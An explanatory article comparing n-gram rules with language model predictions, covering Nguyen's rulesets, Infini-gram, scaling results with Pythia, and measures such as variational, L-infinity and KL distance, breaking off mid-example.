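# How well simple n-gram rules approximate language models of different sizes

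## Language models, n-grams and the question of scale

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue", "green" or "clear" is likely and "refrigerator" is not. Developers build the large language models behind today's chatbots largely by training them to predict words. An n-gram model is a much simpler language model that counts which words followed the last one, two or three words in a body of text and turns the counts into probabilities. The idea goes back to Andrey Markov in 1913 and Claude Shannon in 1948.

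Anyone can check an n-gram model's prediction by looking up the counts behind it, but this isn't possible for a large language model, which computes its predictions from millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. If the two kinds of model often give nearly the same prediction, a good part of the large model's behaviour has a short description. The discussion below covers how good that description is and whether it gets better or worse as language models grow.

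### Tokens, predictions and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The tokenizer splits a rare word into several tokens.

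A language model uses the tokens before a given position, called the context, to compute a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), the study most directly relevant to model size, used a vocabulary of 32,678 tokens, so each prediction consists of 32,678 probabilities, most of them close to zero.

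A large language model computes this list with a neural network, commonly a transformer. The network's output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. At each position in the training text, the network produces a distribution over the next token, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over positions and measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

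Nguyen's standard model, with 160 million parameters, has a loss of about 1.11 nats on simple children's stories, so it gives the right token a probability of about 33% on average (geometric mean). These stories were not in its training data. Researchers measure loss on held-out text because a network can lower its training loss by memorising.

### Counting what came next

The n in "n-gram" is the length of the sequence, including the token to be predicted. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one token of context, a trigram model (n = 3) uses two, and a unigram model uses none and always predicts the overall frequencies. For a context C and a candidate token t, the estimate is

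P(t | C) = count(C followed by t) / count(C followed by anything).

Jurafsky and Martin calculate bigram probabilities from a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so the bigram model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I", and "do" a probability of 1/3.

A trigram model built on the same corpus has no counts for predicting the next word of a new text that begins "eggs and I", because "and I" never occurs in the corpus. The standard remedy is backoff, which drops the earliest word of the context and tries again with the rest. Here that leaves "I", so the model predicts "am" with probability 2/3 and "do" with probability 1/3, as before. If the text began "Sam I" instead, the model would find that context once in the corpus, followed by "am", and would give "am" a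 probability of 1, although a single occurrence is little evidence for such a confident prediction.

In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) introduced Stupid Backoff, a form of this procedure for very large corpora that needs little compute. They trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The version that Nguyen uses as a baseline predicts from the longest ending of the context, up to some maximum length, that occurs in the training data.

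A larger n gives the model more context but fewer examples of each sequence. Jurafsky and Martin report figures for Wall Street Journal text that convert to losses of about 6.9 nats per word for a unigram model, 5.1 for a bigram model and 4.7 for a trigram model, so the extra context helps. These losses are per word on newspaper text and cannot be compared with the 1.11 nats per token above. Examples become scarce quickly as n grows. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million different bigrams and 7 × 10^17 four-word sequences. Nearly all of these never occur. "It cannot be" has only six continuations in the corpus, and a 4-gram model that generates text from it ends up reproducing lines from *King John*.

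A neural network partly avoids this. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) write in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* that neural networks learn representations that let them generalise, whereas n-gram models store counts. A network can treat "Thai food" like "Chinese food" if it has learned that the two are used in similar ways, while a table of counts has a separate row for each. A network can also use far more context. The models in Nguyen's study train on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

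*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) gives an example where longer context matters. A girl called Lily wants either a cat or a dog. In the next sentence, her mother refuses the dog, "so instead she". Many things could follow those three words, so a predictor has to use the previous sentence to predict that Lily gets a cat.

### What counts as a match

In this line of work, a rule is any function that takes a context and returns a next-token distribution. The rules of interest compute this distribution from training-data counts. N-gram models are the simplest examples, and Nguyen adds variants that keep, drop or marginalise individual tokens of the context. A rule's accuracy is how well it predicts the text, and its fidelity is how closely it reproduces a particular language model's predictions, whether or not they are correct.

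A rule can match a language model's prediction when both are wrong about the text, and it can predict the text correctly without matching the model. One of Nguyen's test stories has an example of each. The story has "Roxy loved to climb", but after "Roxy loved to", both the model and the best-fitting rule give "play" as the most probable next token. The rule has matched the model's top choice, though both are wrong about the story. A little later the story has "She climbed", which the tokenizer splits after "climb". After "She", the rule's top choice is "climb", which is correct, and the model's is "would", so the rule fails by the standard of fidelity even though it predicted the story correctly.

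It is easy to confuse how well a rule predicts text with how closely it matches a language model's predictions. Large language models are known to predict text far better than n-gram models, but this does not settle how closely an n-gram rule can match them. A rule could match a model at most positions and do worse only at a few difficult ones, or it could have similar accuracy but be right at quite different positions. Measuring closeness is a separate problem, since one can compare only the top tokens or the whole distributions.

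A second distinction, between describing a model's predictions and explaining them, limits what even a perfect match would mean. Nguyen claims only a description, which in Nguyen's terms gives the form of a prediction without explaining why that form is selected. To describe a prediction, the investigator compares the model's output distribution with the available rules and picks the closest, which is the optimal rule for that context. A different rule may be closest at the next position, and the procedure does not predict which one. An explanation would give reasons why a particular rule applies in a particular context, so the investigator could name the rule before seeing the model's output.

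The difference matters because a large collection of rules has many chances to land near any given prediction. Backoff chooses how much of the context to use from the context and the corpus alone, without using the model's predictions, so a close match between a model and a backoff rule would be a successful forecast. An equally close match between the model and the best of several hundred rules is weaker evidence. Neither kind of match explains why the model and the rule agree, or shows what happens inside the network, which Nguyen treats as a black box. A network's outputs can agree with a table of counts even if the network contains nothing like one.

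### Two meanings of scale

A "bigger" language model can mean one with more parameters or, more loosely, one with more training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) treats scaling and training as two axes along which a model's behaviour can change. Developers who add parameters often add training text as well, so a difference between the old model and the new one has two possible causes. Below, "scale" means the number of parameters unless stated otherwise.

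The amount of training depends on both the size of the corpus and the number of passes over it. Nguyen's standard model makes four passes over its stories. In the comparison of models of different sizes, each model makes only one, because the largest had begun to overfit (to memorise its training text at the expense of new text) at around four. A larger corpus also adds to the counts that the rules use, so more text changes both the rules and the model, while more parameters change only the model.

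Total parameter counts can understate how much models differ in size. Every network has a pair of tables that translate tokens into the network's internal numbers and back, and these hold a large share of a small model's parameters. The smallest model in the original Pythia family has 70 million parameters, but only 18.9 million are outside the tables. The largest has 12 billion, with 11.3 billion outside the tables. The largest model is therefore about 170 times the size of the smallest by total parameters, but about 600 times by parameters outside the tables, the count Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses.

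Since the rules come from the training text, the comparison works only for models whose training text the investigator can get hold of. This is why the evidence concerns fairly small models and well-documented corpora:

- TinyStories, the corpus that Eldan and Li built, consists of short stories that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, about 480 million tokens in Nguyen's version.
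- Wikipedia serves as the harder and more varied test, with 4.4 billion tokens in Nguyen's training set.
- The Pile, which Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, assembled from 22 sources including web pages, biomedical papers, program code and court opinions, is an English corpus of 825 gibibytes.
- Pythia is a public family of language models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters in the original release and down to 14 million with later additions, that trained on the Pile.

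Pythia is especially useful here because researchers can compare models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order, or follow one model through its training. In the original suite, all models that used the same version of the Pile were trained on the same sequence of about 300 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues published 154 checkpoints, or saved states, of each model, from the first step of training to the last.

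### Three possible answers

A fixed set of short-context rules might approximate larger language models less well than smaller ones, about equally well, or better, and there is a reasonable argument for each possibility.

The story of Lily and the cat illustrates why n-gram rules might approximate larger models less well. A rule that uses three tokens cannot draw on the previous sentence, while a larger network has more capacity to learn how distant words affect the next one. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have to rely on n-gram-like predictions, while larger ones can learn more complex relations between words. On this view, as models get better at using distant context, their predictions move further from anything a short rule could produce.

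However, much of a text can be predicted from the few words before each position. "Once upon a" is usually followed by "time", and the first half of a split word usually determines the second. Small models already predict these cases well, and there is no reason to expect large models to treat them differently. If such cases make up most of the text, the average fidelity of n-gram rules will change little with model size, even if it changes considerably at the remaining positions.

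The case for a rise starts from the loss. Suppose a context C occurs k times in the training text and token t follows it k_t times. For a model that had nothing but C to go on, the average loss at those places would be

−Σ (k_t / k) ln p(t),

where p(t) is the probability the model gives to t and the sum runs over all tokens. This expression is smallest exactly when p(t) = k_t / k for every t, and that is the n-gram prediction. So training pushes the model towards the counts, and, as Nguyen notes, pushes harder the more often the context occurs. A network with more parameters, or with better training, might be expected to get closer to the minimum.

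The weak point is the assumption that the model sees only C. In training, a three-token context almost always comes at the end of a much longer one, and the network can lower its loss by using the earlier tokens wherever they help. Nguyen raises this mismatch and considers it unclear in principle how well a model should match the short-context counts. The same training objective thus supports both the first answer and the third. Which one is right depends on whether larger models use their additional capacity to draw on distant words or to record local frequencies more exactly. They could well do both, in which case they would move away from rules with one or two tokens of context and towards rules with six or seven, and no single answer would hold for all n-grams.

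## How n-gram rules are built and matched to a model

To test whether larger models match short-context rules less closely and long-context rules more closely, researchers need both kinds of rule. Ordinary n-gram models work poorly for long contexts because these rarely recur exactly in new text. Nguyen addresses this by letting a rule ignore parts of the context.

### Keeping, dropping and replacing tokens

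A rule treats each token of the context in one of three ways. It keeps the token (written +), drops it (−), or puts a wildcard in its place (*), which any single token can match. A pattern σ lists these symbols, one per token, and S_σ(C) stands for what the pattern leaves of the context C. The rule's prediction for a candidate token t is

R_σ(t | C) = count(S_σ(C) followed by t) / count(S_σ(C) followed by anything).

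If every symbol in the pattern is +, the rule gives the ordinary n-gram estimate. A pattern shorter than the context drops the tokens further back, and the empty pattern gives the unigram model.

Dropping a token from the context is different from replacing it with a wildcard. If a rule drops "tired" from "the tired dog", it counts what came after each occurrence of "the dog". If it replaces "tired" with a wildcard, it counts what came after "the", any one token, and "dog", so it pools "the tired dog" with "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". The difference also matters at the end of the context. For a four-token context, the pattern ++−− counts what came immediately after the first two tokens, while ++** counts what came after those two and any two further tokens.

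The closest rule for "Roxy loved to" uses both operations. The tokenizer splits "Roxy" into two tokens, and the rule drops one and allows any token in place of the other. The resulting pattern is a full stop, any token, "loved" and "to". It matches any sentence that opens with a single token followed by "loved to", and it occurs 279,605 times in the training data.

Nguyen bases the three operations loosely on attention, the part of a transformer that gives each earlier token a weight when the network computes a prediction. Keeping a token corresponds to a positive weight, and dropping it to a weight of zero. The wildcard stands for cases where it matters that some adjective precedes "dog" but not which one. This analogy motivates the rules but isn't evidence that a network follows them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a circuit of two attention layers can do something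 similar by comparing the current context with earlier ones, allowing gaps in the match, and giving more weight to contexts that overlap more. But that circuit searches the prompt, while Nguyen's rules use counts from the training data.

The length M of the longest pattern sets how far back the rules can look. For each M, Nguyen defines three rulesets:

- The suffix ruleset keeps every token in the pattern, so it holds the ordinary n-gram rules with up to M tokens of context.
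- The subgram ruleset allows a rule to keep or drop each token.
- The "all" ruleset allows wildcards as well.

Each ruleset contains the one before it.

### Choosing the closest rule

The optimal rule for a context is the one whose prediction is closest to the model's. Nguyen mainly measures closeness by variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two predictions assign to each token.

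As an invented example of the procedure, suppose that "the tired dog" is followed by either "slept" or something else. The model gives "slept" a probability of 0.35, and the training data contain the following counts.

| What the rule looks up | Places found | Followed by "slept" | Probability of "slept" | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tired dog | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| the dog | 2,000 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
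| the * dog | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

With two outcomes, the distance is the difference in the probability of "slept". The wildcard rule is the closest to the model, at ½(|0.35 − 0.30| + |0.65 − 0.70|) = 0.05. The other two rules are both 0.25 away, but in opposite directions. They would differ on top-1 agreement, because the full-context rule makes "slept" the more probable outcome, whereas the model and the rule that drops "tired" both make it the less probable one.

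A model could arrive at exactly 0.35 without treating "tired" like any other adjective. For example, it could average the other two rules, giving equal weight to "the tired dog" and "the dog". The wildcard rule would still be optimal even though the model never used it, so the optimal rule can describe a prediction without explaining how the model made it.

### How many rules there are

The size of a ruleset affects how meaningful a close match is. A ruleset has fewer rules than patterns because many patterns produce the same rule. A wildcard or dropped token at the start of a pattern adds nothing, so every distinct pattern can begin with a kept token. Between kept tokens, or after the last one, only the number of wildcards matters, not the order of wildcards and dropped tokens. For example, +−*+ and +*−+ both leave the first token, one wildcard and the last token.

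A kept token followed by a gap of g tokens can therefore have from 0 to g wildcards. That makes g + 1 possibilities, which is also the length of the block formed by the token and its gap. To count the patterns that span exactly M tokens, one splits M into blocks in every possible way, multiplies the block lengths within each split, and adds up the products. For M = 3, the splits are 3, 2 + 1, 1 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1, with products 3, 2, 2 and 1, so there are 8 patterns. For M from 1 to 7, the counts are 1, 3, 8, 21, 55, 144 and 377. From the third on, each count is three times the previous count, minus the count before that.

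The "all" ruleset for a given M also includes every shorter pattern and the unigram rule, so the totals for M = 1 to 7 are 2, 5, 13, 34, 89, 233 and 610. Nguyen gives the same first six totals in a footnote but 378 for M = 7, in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version. This looks like a mistake, because 378 counts only the unigram rule and the 377 patterns that span exactly seven tokens. The experiments evidently included the shorter patterns too, since several of the optimal rules in the printed examples look back only two or three tokens. The error is therefore probably confined to the footnote, and 610 is the relevant total for judging how much freedom the procedure has.

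With M = 7, the subgram ruleset has 2^7 = 128 rules because each rule either keeps or drops each of the seven tokens. The suffix ruleset has 8 rules, one for each context length from zero to seven.

These totals are upper limits at any given position, because some rules may give no prediction there. If what remains of the context never occurs in the training data, the formula divides zero by zero. Dropping or replacing tokens makes a match more likely, as does a larger corpus. Nguyen counted n-grams after cutting the training text into the 2,048-token sequences used to train the model, so a phrase split across two sequences contributes to neither the model's training nor the rules.

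### How close the rules come

The main test uses the 160-million-parameter model after four passes over TinyStories. Nguyen drew 100 stories at random from the held-out set, about 22,000 tokens, and for each prediction found the rule with the smallest variational distance from the model's prediction. Nguyen also scored the single backoff rule, with the same limit of M tokens.

| Ruleset | Rules at M = 7 | Top-1 agreement, M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 5 | M = 7 | Average distance, M = 7 |
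|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 610 | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% | 0.274 |
| Subgram | 128 | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% | 0.335 |
| Suffix | 8 | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 0.381 |
| Backoff | 1 | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% | 0.466 |

With one token of context, the rules and the model have the same top token at fewer than a third of positions. With seven tokens and the full ruleset, this rises to 78.0%. At three tokens of context, the full ruleset, which includes wildcards and dropped tokens, is only about two points ahead of plain suffixes. At seven tokens the lead is over twelve points, as one would expect if exact matches for long contexts are scarce.

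At every position, the backoff rule is one of the eight suffix rules. The suffix ruleset scores 8.9 points higher only because any of the eight can be picked once the model's answer is known, while backoff always takes the longest match. Part of that gain may reflect how the model actually predicts, since a seven-token match that occurs once in the corpus is poor evidence, and a well-trained model should use a shorter, more frequent context instead. The rest may come only from picking the rule after the answer is known, and the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

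Nguyen calls the 78% "perhaps a remarkably high figure", given that the model's own top token is correct only 69.6% of the time. This comparison makes the 78% look more impressive than it is, because the optimal rule is whichever of several hundred candidates best matches the model. The actual next word in a story isn't selected to match the model, and it is often just one of several good options.

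Nguyen's abstract reports agreement of 79% on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia (78.9% and 67.7% before rounding). Both figures use the full ruleset with seven tokens and choose the optimal rule by L-infinity distance, the largest difference in the probability of any single token. Choosing by variational distance gives 78.0% and 65.0%. The Wikipedia figure comes from a different model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, was trained for one pass over its data, and was tested on ten held-out sequences of 2,048 tokens. Michaelov and colleagues say the 68–79% range depends on the dataset and the way of choosing the optimal rule. Model size and training length vary too, so the drop from 79% to 68% doesn't show how scale affects agreement.

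### The advantage of choosing afterwards

One objection to these numbers is that Nguyen picks each rule after seeing the model's prediction. Adding rules to a ruleset can never leave its best rule further from that prediction, even if the added rules are useless. Top-1 agreement can fall, because Nguyen selects rules by distance, but it will tend to rise too. Some of the rise to 78% would therefore occur even if the language model made no use of n-grams.

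Nguyen considers an extreme version of the problem, in which the ruleset has one "one-hot" rule for each token in the vocabulary, and each rule gives its token a probability of 1 whatever the context. One of these rules always has the same top token as the model, so top-1 agreement would be 100%, although the rules contain no information about language. Nguyen replies that such rules would do badly on distance. If a model divides its probability evenly among n tokens, every one-hot rule is at least (n − 1)/n away, which is 0.5 for two tokens. The average distance of the real rules falls from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven, which Nguyen takes to show that the larger rulesets "are truly better approximating the predictions".

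Adding rules can only lower the distance, so only the size of the drop can count as evidence. The one-hot rules are a stronger baseline here than the reply suggests. The distance between a one-hot rule and a prediction is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the rule's token, so the smallest distance a one-hot rule can reach is 1 minus the model's highest probability. If the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, its highest probability averages about 0.70 on these stories, and the one-hot rules would reach an average distance of about 0.30. Nguyen's full ruleset does slightly better than that with seven tokens (0.274) and slightly worse with six (0.316), while the subgram and suffix rulesets do worse even with seven. One-hot rules do this well because the next token in a children's story is often nearly certain, and at such positions any rule that predicts the right token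 is close to the model's prediction.

By the same estimate, Nguyen's rules come closer to the larger model than one-hot rules do on Wikipedia. The model's top token is correct 54.9% of the time there, so one-hot rules would average a distance of about 0.45, against 0.388 for Nguyen's. Nguyen's rules also come closer on the stories if distance is measured by L-infinity, reaching 0.170 while the one-hot rules stay at about 0.30. There are also at most 610 of Nguyen's rules, against 32,678 one-hot rules. Nguyen's rules therefore capture something that the one-hot rules miss. But a low average distance is weaker evidence than it appears, and a model that grows more confident will move closer to one-hot rules whatever it has learned, which complicates comparisons between models.

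One-hot rules are also present in the real ruleset. If a rule's remaining context occurs only once in the training data, the rule gives the one continuation found there a probability of 1. In the passage about Roxy, Nguyen lists the number of matches behind each of 56 optimal rules. Ten of them have three matches or fewer, including four with only one, while the rules that complete "Once upon a time" have more than a million. The average over all positions gives rules with few matches the same weight as rules with many, although those with few are the most likely to have been selected by luck.

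One way to measure that luck would be to compare the model's prediction at one position with the rules computed from the context at an unrelated position, and record how close the best of them comes. These mismatched rules would be about as numerous as the real ones and based on similar counts, but they would contain no information about the context in question. The amount by which the real rules beat them would be the part of the match that comes from the context. Another check would be to train a selector to pick a rule from the context alone and score its choices on new text, which would test whether the rules can predict the model's output in advance. Nguyen reports neither check and leaves the question of why a particular rule applies to future work.

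The closest thing to a control in the existing results is the backoff rule, which is chosen without using the model's output. On Wikipedia, extending it from three tokens of context to seven raises its agreement with the 1.4-billion-parameter model by only one point, from 42.9% to 43.9%, and its average L-infinity distance gets worse, from 0.359 to 0.405. Over the same range, the distance of the best rule in the full ruleset falls from 0.290 to 0.150. So the longest available match stops being a better guide to the model after about three tokens. Some longer rule usually comes closer, but identifying it requires the model's output.

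Nguyen also compares separate training runs as evidence that the matches are more than luck. Predictions that stay the same from run to run tend to be close to those of some suffix rule, even when the same rule is used for every run.

### One rule without a length limit

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead tests a single rule, backoff with no limit on match length, which does not depend on any model's output.

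Storing counts for sequences of every length would take too much space, since even a table of five-token sequences takes 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues instead use a suffix array, a list of all positions in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins at each. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the places of the first and last give the count. On a corpus of trillions of tokens, a lookup takes about 20 milliseconds, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand.

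Liu and colleagues counted n-grams across 360 billion tokens of the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test set, and made predictions for held-out human-written documents. The longest match had a median length of six tokens. The rule agreed with the text on 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram rule on the same data. Agreement rose above 75% where the match was at least 15 tokens long. It was 75% where the corpus contained only one continuation, as it did for over half of all tokens. These tokens therefore account for at least 37 of the 47 percentage points.

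"Agreement" here means that the rule gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. The 47% therefore measures accuracy against human text and is not comparable to Nguyen's 78%, which measures fidelity to a model. The threshold may also exaggerate the lead over the 5-gram rule. A rule that spreads its probability over several tokens can rank the correct one first and still give it less than 0.5, whereas a long match with a single continuation always gives that continuation a probability of 1.

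One of their experiments does come close to measuring fidelity. They gave language models the first 50 tokens of a document and let them continue, always taking the most probable token. When the rule agrees with this text, it therefore agrees with the model's top choice. The rule agreed with the generated text about as often as with human text. That rate is close to the 43.9% that Nguyen's backoff rule reaches on Wikipedia, though the measure, the models and the texts all differ.

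Liu and colleagues ran this test on models from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Larger models produced text with slightly longer matches in the corpus and higher agreement. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models memorise more and copy more readily. The result covers long matches, not rules with two or three tokens. Each model also continued its own text, so the contexts differed between model sizes, which confounds the comparison.

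The longest-match rule can disagree with a language model even when the match is long. Where Meta's Llama-2 models gave the actual next token a very low probability, the rule still put most of its probability on that token more than 20% of the time, and 50% of the time when the corpus had only one continuation.

Mixing the two predictions shows the same difference. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the rule's distribution and the model's, and measured how much it closed the gap between the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and the perfect value of 1. For four models themselves trained on the Pile, the mixture closed 22% of the gap at 125 million parameters, 13% at 1.3 billion, 12% at 2.7 billion and 10% at 6.7 billion. It would have gained nothing if these models already reproduced the longest-match counts. The gain may shrink because larger models have learned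 more of the counts, or only because they get the same tokens right by other means.

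## Measuring the distance between a model and a rule

Whether n-gram rules fit larger models better or worse can depend on the measure. In Nguyen's comparison of three model sizes, the L-infinity distance between a model and its closest rule grows with model size, while the variational distance shrinks slightly for the longest rules. Both measures compare the full next-token distributions of the model and the rule. Michaelov and colleagues compare only the probabilities that the model and the rule give to the word that actually occurred.

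### Variational distance and L-infinity distance

Let p(t) be the probability that the model gives to token t, and q(t) the probability that the rule gives to it. The variational distance is

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It equals the share of probability that one would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other, so a distance of 0.20 means moving 20%. The measure rewards overlap and largely ignores rare tokens. If the rule gives a token one chance in a thousand and the model gives it one in a million, that token adds only about 0.0005 to the distance. A small distance also doesn't guarantee the same top choice. Two predictions that split 52 to 48 and 48 to 52 between the same two tokens are only 0.04 apart, but their top tokens differ.

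The L-infinity distance looks only at the token on which the two distributions differ most:

L∞(p, q) = max |p(t) − q(t)|.

This measure never exceeds the variational distance, and the two are equal when the rule puts all its probability on one token. It is lower when the model and the rule agree on the most likely tokens, and the number of smaller disagreements doesn't affect it.

The L-infinity distance can be misleading when both distributions are flat. Two probabilities can't differ by more than the larger one, so the distance can't exceed the highest probability in either distribution. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over half of Nguyen's 32,678 tokens and the rule does the same over the other half. The two distributions have no tokens in common, so their variational distance is 1, the maximum. But each token has a probability of only about 0.00006, so the L-infinity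 distance is also about 0.00006, which looks like an almost perfect match.

An untrained network gives every token about the same probability. Nguyen points out that it would therefore have a low L-infinity distance to many bad, flat rules, which makes the measure unsuitable for following a model through training, so Nguyen uses variational distance throughout the main analysis.

### KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance

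The KL divergence from the rule to the model is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(t) ln(q(t) / p(t)).

The KL divergence used here is the average extra loss, in nats, that the model would have compared with the rule if the next token were drawn at random from the rule's distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It penalises a model for giving too little probability to any token that is possible under the rule, and the penalty is heavy when that probability is near zero. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.

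The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal for n-gram rules. A rule based on 50 places in the training data can give a nonzero probability to at most 50 tokens, while a transformer gives one to every token. KL(p ‖ q) divides by the rule's probabilities, so it is infinite whenever the rule gives zero probability to a token and the model doesn't, which happens at practically every position. Nguyen notes that only KL(q ‖ p) would be usable.

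Even in that direction, the divergence has no upper limit. If a rule is based on only one observed continuation and the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.0001, the divergence is 9.2 nats, as much as the total from 92 positions with a divergence of 0.1 each. The variational distance there is 0.9999, and it can't go above 1. Nguyen therefore prefers variational distance, which is symmetric, stays finite for sparse rules and keeps a few extreme positions from dominating the average.

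Another remedy would be smoothing, which removes the zeros. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* describes several methods. The simplest adds a small number λ to every count. In the earlier example, "slept" follows "the tired dog" in 30 of 50 places, a probability of 0.60. With Nguyen's vocabulary of 32,678 tokens and λ = 1, the smoothed probability would be 31 / (50 + 32,678), or about 0.001. With λ = 0.01 it would be about 0.08. The divergence would then depend heavily on λ, which has nothing to do with the language model. More refined methods give the missing tokens probabilities based on shorter contexts. They distort the rule less, but they mix several context lengths, so the comparison no longer tests any one of them.

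There are still good reasons to use KL divergence. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, generated strings from random n-gram models, trained small transformers on them, and measured the KL divergence from each n-gram model to the transformer. They prefer it to proxies such as next-symbol accuracy because it compares the two models as probability distributions. Standard training also minimises KL divergence.

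That last argument is strong in their experiment, where the n-gram model generates the text and the divergence is exactly the transformer's avoidable loss. With natural text, a transformer can reduce its loss by using earlier words that the rule doesn't use, so the training objective gives no special reason to measure KL divergence from that rule.

Svete and colleagues measured KL divergence over whole strings. They could only estimate it, by subtracting one average loss from another on 30,000 test strings. Some of their estimates were negative, and the average in one setting was −1.00, although a true KL divergence is never below zero. Nguyen's comparisons would avoid this problem because they use single next-token distributions, for which one can compute the divergence exactly by adding up its terms.

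The Jensen-Shannon distance keeps the logarithms but avoids the infinities by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = √(½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)).

The midpoint is above zero wherever p or q is, so the distance is always finite. It is symmetric and never exceeds √(ln 2), or about 0.83. It is more sensitive than variational distance to relative differences between small probabilities, but its values are harder to interpret. Nguyen tried it and got results similar to those from variational distance.

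### Top-1 agreement

Nguyen reports top-1 agreement as well because it is easier to interpret than a distance. Two distributions can have ties for first place, so the score at one position is

(number of top tokens they share) / (number of tokens that are top in either).

Without ties, this measure is 1 if the top tokens match and 0 if they don't. Ties are common among sparse rules. If a context occurs twice in the training data with two different continuations, the rule gives each a probability of 0.5, and a model whose top token is either one scores 0.5.

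Top-1 agreement measures only whether the model and the rule have the same most likely token. A model that gives "time" a probability of 0.99 agrees fully with a rule that gives it 0.34 and two other tokens 0.33 each. If the rule's probabilities shifted by one percentage point, the two could disagree. Because one-hot rules reach 100% trivially, top-1 agreement should be reported with a distance between the model's and the rule's probability distributions.

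### Comparing only the word that occurred

Michaelov and colleagues take one word from each of about 78,000 sentences and record its log-probability (the logarithm of its probability) under the model and under an n-gram rule. They then calculate the Pearson correlation

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)²),

where x and y are the two log-probabilities of a word, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, and the sums run over the words. They also report the Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and so measures only whether the two put the words in the same order.

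This needs far fewer lookups than comparing whole distributions, and works for scores that aren't probabilities. Nguyen's backoff rule uses one context length for all candidate words, but the version that Michaelov and colleagues use shortens the context for each word separately. If "yawned" never follows "the tired dog", its score is 0.4 times its score after "tired dog". If it never follows "tired dog" either, the rule shortens the context again in the same way, down to single words if necessary. The probabilities of the words that do follow the full context already sum to 1, so these extra scores push the total above 1, and distances between distributions no longer have their usual meaning.

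A high correlation means that the rule and the model give relatively high probabilities to the same words, but the probabilities themselves may differ. Suppose a rule gives three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and a model gives them 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. The correlation between their log-probabilities is 1, because the model's are exactly twice the rule's. Taking logarithms also makes the gap between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand as wide as the gap between 5% and 50%, so rare words can dominate the result. The calculation also leaves out how the model spreads its probability over the words that didn't occur.

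A deeper problem is that two predictors of the same text will correlate even if they work in unrelated ways, because some words are easier to predict than others. Any competent language model will give the easy words higher probabilities, just as an n-gram rule does.

The choice of words also affects the measurement. Michaelov and colleagues use only words that are a single token in every model's vocabulary, which excludes the easily predicted second halves of split words. A correlation over whole words therefore can't show how closely a rule matches a model on running text.

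To separate overlapping influences, Michaelov and colleagues also fit a linear regression that predicts the model's log-probability for each word from three quantities: the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. The overlap is considerable, since one of their similarity measures has a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with unigram log-probability. They first put all variables on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The share of variance explained is

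R² = 1 − Σ (actual − fitted)² / Σ (actual − average)².

R² is 1 if the regression reproduces every log-probability and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. With one predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 means that the predictor explains 64% of the variance.

Michaelov and colleagues fit new weights for each model and each stage of training, so a high R² shows that some weighted mixture of rules fits, but doesn't show that the model follows any one rule. This is much less flexible than Nguyen's method, which chooses a new rule at every position, because the same weights apply to all 78,000 words. R² was almost the same on held-out words. R² is harder to compare between models because it depends on how much each model's log-probabilities vary. If the average squared error is 1 for two models, but the total variance is 4 for one and 8 for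 the other, R² is 0.75 and 0.875, even though the regression is equally accurate for both.

### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose a children's story has reached "Lily saw a" and only four words can follow. All the numbers are invented.

| | cat | dog | bird | frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Large model | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

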